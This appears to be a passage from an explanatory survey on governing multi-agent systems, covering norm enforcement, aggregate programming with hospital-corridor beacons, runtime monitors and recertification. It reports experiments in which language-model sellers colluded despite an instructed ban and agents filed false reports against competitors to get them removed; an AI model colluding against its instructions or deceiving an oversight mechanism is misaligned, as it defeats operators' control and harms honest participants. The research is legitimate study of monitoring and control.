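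*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement, which detects and penalises it. At the narrow stretch of the hospital corridor, a barrier that admits one machine at a time would be regimentation, while charging the owner of any machine that blocks the stretch for more than a minute would be enforcement. A companion paper with the same title (2026) describes early software for both tasks. Designers specified roles and rules in a program called ISLANDER, and another program, AMELI, mediated the agents' interactions and applied sanctions.

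A sanction deters a violation if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If blocking the corridor saves the cleaning machine's owner £2 each time, and the hospital notices one case in ten, the charge has to be more than £20. Even then, it deters only an agent or owner that responds to costs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that traditional research on norms assumes that the experimenter designed the agents' reasoning. Researchers may not know how a penalty affects a language model's decisions, so they have to find out by experiment.

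Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran such an experiment in a simulated market. Two sellers, running on the same or different language models, repeatedly chose how much of several products to supply. They could raise their profits by dividing the products between them instead of competing. The institution checked the public market results for signs of this and applied published penalties, without altering the sellers' decisions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs with no rules and in 5.6% of 90 runs with the institution. A ban on collusion in the sellers' instructions brought no reliable improvement.

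This is good evidence that enforcement can succeed where an instruction fails. But the researchers set the demand for each product themselves, which makes collusion easier to recognise. In a real market, two firms may specialise in different products simply because each is better at making its own.

An operator that cannot watch everything can let agents report one another, but agents may misuse the reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments where half the agents were inclined to break the rules. Their simplest mechanism removed any agent that another reported. In two of the environments, it removed compliant agents about as fast as violators, because some agents filed false reports against competitors. The researchers then tried mechanisms that tracked each agent's reliability and increased the penalty for repeated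 misbehaviour. The best of these halved wrongful removals while catching the same share of violators.

The enforcement mechanism therefore also needs testing, with agents that try to exploit it. Removing an agent also works only if it cannot return under a new name. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention changing identities among the open problems in preventing collusion. A marketplace could require registration, but this would make it less open.

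Supporters of institutions have long claimed that an institution's guarantees hold regardless of how its agents work internally. According to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), this claim rested on how engineers had built the software, and they had formally verified it only in some cases. The paper tests the claim by changing how the agents make decisions while keeping the institution the same. It contrasts this test with GovSim, a simulated shared resource in which results collapsed when weaker language models ran the agents. GovSim did not enforce any of the outcomes it scored, so its results do not contradict the claim, but they do show that an institution cannot be expected to guarantee anything it does not enforce.

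Norms are a poor defence against harm that must not happen even once, because a sanction comes after the violation. A hospital would want a barrier to prevent collisions, but could use charges to discourage delays.

### Programming a group as a whole

Aggregate programming, also called aggregate computing, treats a group of devices as one machine. The programmer writes a single program for the whole group, and every device runs it repeatedly using its own data and its neighbours' latest results. *Software Engineering for Collective Cyber-Physical Ecosystems* (Casadei, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a leading way to program large collections of devices that has been in development for more than ten years.

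A common building block calculates how many hops each device is from a source. Suppose that five beacons stand in a line along the hospital corridor, each in radio contact only with the beacons next to it. The source is the beacon beside the robots' charger, and a robot finds the charger by always moving to the neighbouring beacon with the lowest number. In each round, every beacon applies the same rule:

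- If it is the source, it shows 0.
- Otherwise, it shows one more than the lowest number its neighbours showed in the previous round.

At first the charger is beside beacon 1, and the other beacons show infinity because they have no information.

| Round | Beacon 1 | Beacon 2 | Beacon 3 | Beacon 4 | Beacon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
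| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The hospital then moves the charger to the other end of the corridor, beside beacon 5.

| Round after the move | Beacon 1 | Beacon 2 | Beacon 3 | Beacon 4 | Beacon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, a robot at beacon 3 would have gone to beacon 2, away from the charger, because beacon 2's number was still based on what beacon 1 had shown before the move. After three rounds, every beacon shows the right number again, without any instruction to correct itself.

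### What self-stabilisation promises

The hop-distance rule is self-stabilising, an idea that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1974. If its inputs and connections stop changing, a self-stabilising system reaches a correct state from any starting state and stays there. An engineer therefore doesn't have to test every combination of wrong numbers that a fault might leave behind.

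The proof of the hop-distance rule is short. After one round, only the source can show less than 1. After two rounds, only the source and its neighbours can show less than 2. The pattern continues with each round, so numbers that are too low disappear. The source shows 0 after the first round, its neighbours show at most 1 after the second, and the beacons beyond them at most 2 after the third, so numbers that are too high also disappear. The five beacons in the line therefore need at most five rounds. The same argument works for any number of devices in any connected arrangement, so it also covers devices that join or leave, provided the changes eventually stop.

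If the changes do not stop, the guarantee is of little use. Suppose the charger switches between the two ends of the corridor every two rounds. A switch takes three rounds to spread through the line, so the five numbers will never again all be right at the same time.

The rule also fails if there is no source, as when someone removes the charger. Every beacon's number should then be infinity, but the beacons keep calculating from one another's old numbers, which rise slowly and without end, and robots keep looking for the missing charger. A designer can fix this by treating any number above the length of the longest possible route as "no charger".

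Finally, every device has to follow the rule. If beacon 3 is broken and always shows 0, the line still settles, but at the wrong values (2, 1, 0, 1, 0), and robots near beacons 1 and 2 head for the broken beacon. Aggregate programming therefore suits a fleet or sensor network that has one owner, or whose owners all agree to run the same program, but not a market in which each firm wants to run its own.

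In their review of the field, Casadei and colleagues describe simulation as an invaluable tool for studying collective behaviour, so the proofs have not removed the need to run the system. For example, a proof that the beacons will eventually be right does not show how many of the hospital's robots will run out of power before then.

### A monitor with three verdicts

In runtime verification, a small program called a monitor does the checking. Suppose that robot A must deliver its medicine before its low-battery warning comes on. The monitor starts at "undecided" and reads events as they occur:

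| Trace so far | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Robot leaves the pharmacy | Undecided |
| Robot leaves the pharmacy, passes the lift | Undecided |
| Robot leaves the pharmacy, passes the lift, delivers the medicine | Satisfied |
| Robot leaves the pharmacy, passes the lift, battery warning comes on | Violated |

Once the monitor has reported "satisfied" or "violated", no later event can change the verdict. Some properties don't allow all three verdicts. For example, a monitor checking that two robots never collide can report "violated", but it can't report "satisfied" while the robots are still running, because they could still collide.

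The reverse is true of "the robot will eventually deliver the medicine", which a delivery satisfies but no finite trace can refute. However long a monitor waits before declaring a violation, the robot might deliver the medicine one second later, which would make the verdict wrong. In the railway tunnel example, no finite trace can confirm or refute the property that every red signal eventually turns green, so when the train disappears inside the tunnel, the monitor remains undecided forever.

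When a requirement says that something must eventually happen, engineers usually add a deadline so that a monitor can detect a violation. "The robot delivers the medicine within ten minutes" can be refuted after ten minutes, but somebody has to choose the deadline, and the monitor needs a reliable clock.

A monitor doesn't need a model of the agents, so it can check a stranger's agent as easily as the hospital's own. Its verdict is correct for the observed run if it receives every relevant event in the right order. If the delivery and the battery warning come half a second apart, but the clocks that record them differ by a second, the monitor may get them in the wrong order and give a wrong verdict. To prevent collisions rather than only report them, the hospital would have to monitor a stricter property, such as robots staying at least three metres apart, and stop the robots when they violate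 it.

### Combining monitoring with model checking

Monitoring can also cover questions that a model checker cannot settle. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) applies an earlier suggestion, "model check what you can, runtime verify the rest", to the question of whether a group of agents has a strategy for reaching a goal. This question is undecidable in general if each agent sees only part of the situation but remembers what it has seen.

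The procedure looks for parts of the model in which every agent can see the whole situation, because a model checker can always reach an answer there. A monitor then checks whether the real system does what the rest of the property requires. In the hospital, a model checker might prove that two robots can always complete their deliveries once both are in the lobby, where they can see each other. The monitor would report when both had arrived. The combined result holds only for that run, because in another run the robots may never reach the lobby.

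One successful run shows that the agents can reach the goal if they all cooperate. Ferrando and Malvone conclude from a failed run that the agents cannot reach the goal without cooperating. Strictly, one failure shows only that the agents can fail, since they might succeed without cooperating in another run. The procedure always finishes, but its answer may be "inconclusive".

### Recertifying a system while it runs

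Certification normally happens once, before a product enters service. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) argue in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems* that this cannot work for vehicles that make and exchange plans as they travel, because the system in operation is no longer the one the authorities certified. They conclude that such systems need new validation and certification at runtime.

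Their talk mostly addresses a related problem, how to keep the number of tests manageable. They propose testing each module of a vehicle thoroughly enough to reveal any deviation from its model, and then testing the whole vehicle only in realistic scenarios. For example, one module of a freight train's controller must brake for an obstacle if the train is moving and do nothing if the train has stopped. Three tests, each with two or three speed readings, are enough to detect any deviation in this module.

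That guarantee holds only if the code has no more internal states than the engineers assumed. Code with a hidden counter that disabled the brakes at the hundredth obstacle would pass all three tests, so the engineers have to inspect the code to justify the assumption. An owner can inspect the code in its own train, but not in another company's. Eder and colleagues listed trials with trains, robots, cars and drones as next steps, so their approach was still a proposal.

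Some parts of recertification are already practical. When the leased cleaning machine arrives, the hospital could check in under a second whether a revised right-of-way protocol still meets its requirements. It could then test the machine against the protocol, admit it, and keep running a monitor that can order it out of the corridor. These steps would not reveal the crowding that the fifth robot caused, because every machine can follow the protocol even when the corridor is too busy. To detect crowding, the hospital would also have to recalculate the corridor's capacity each time a machine joined.

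### Can anyone engineer emergent behaviour?

Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, doubts that engineers can design emergent behaviour systematically. Engineers assemble parts with fixed functions to get a predictable result, but an autonomous agent's function changes with the situation, as when an ant switches from building the nest to defending it. The more freedom agents have, the less an engineer can guarantee about the system they form. Fromm concludes that no formal method can turn a desired overall behaviour into rules for individual agents, and that engineers should instead work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a system, testing them by experiment and improving the design step by step.

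The hop-distance rule is a counterexample to the general claim. No beacon knows the corridor's layout, and the correct distances emerge from exchanges between neighbours. Yet a short proof shows that the rule works for any number of beacons. With information-based protocols, engineers can also prove properties of a whole system before anyone has written the agents.

Fromm's argument is stronger for agents that pursue their own interests. Researchers found by experiment, as Fromm recommends, that penalties reduced collusion in the simulated market while a written ban did not, and how often agents misused a reporting system. Nobody had derived either result from a theory. Fromm also accepts that engineers may be able to predict what kinds of behaviour will appear, though not exactly when or where. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a marketplace operator who expects some collusion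 can prepare a response without knowing which sellers will collude.

None of the four recent evaluations that report figures measured what happens when independent owners bring their own agents to a working system, where an owner who loses money under the rules can rewrite its agent overnight. The two on norms, both from 2026, used only simulations. The two on the purchase and sale protocols checked mathematical models without running any agents.
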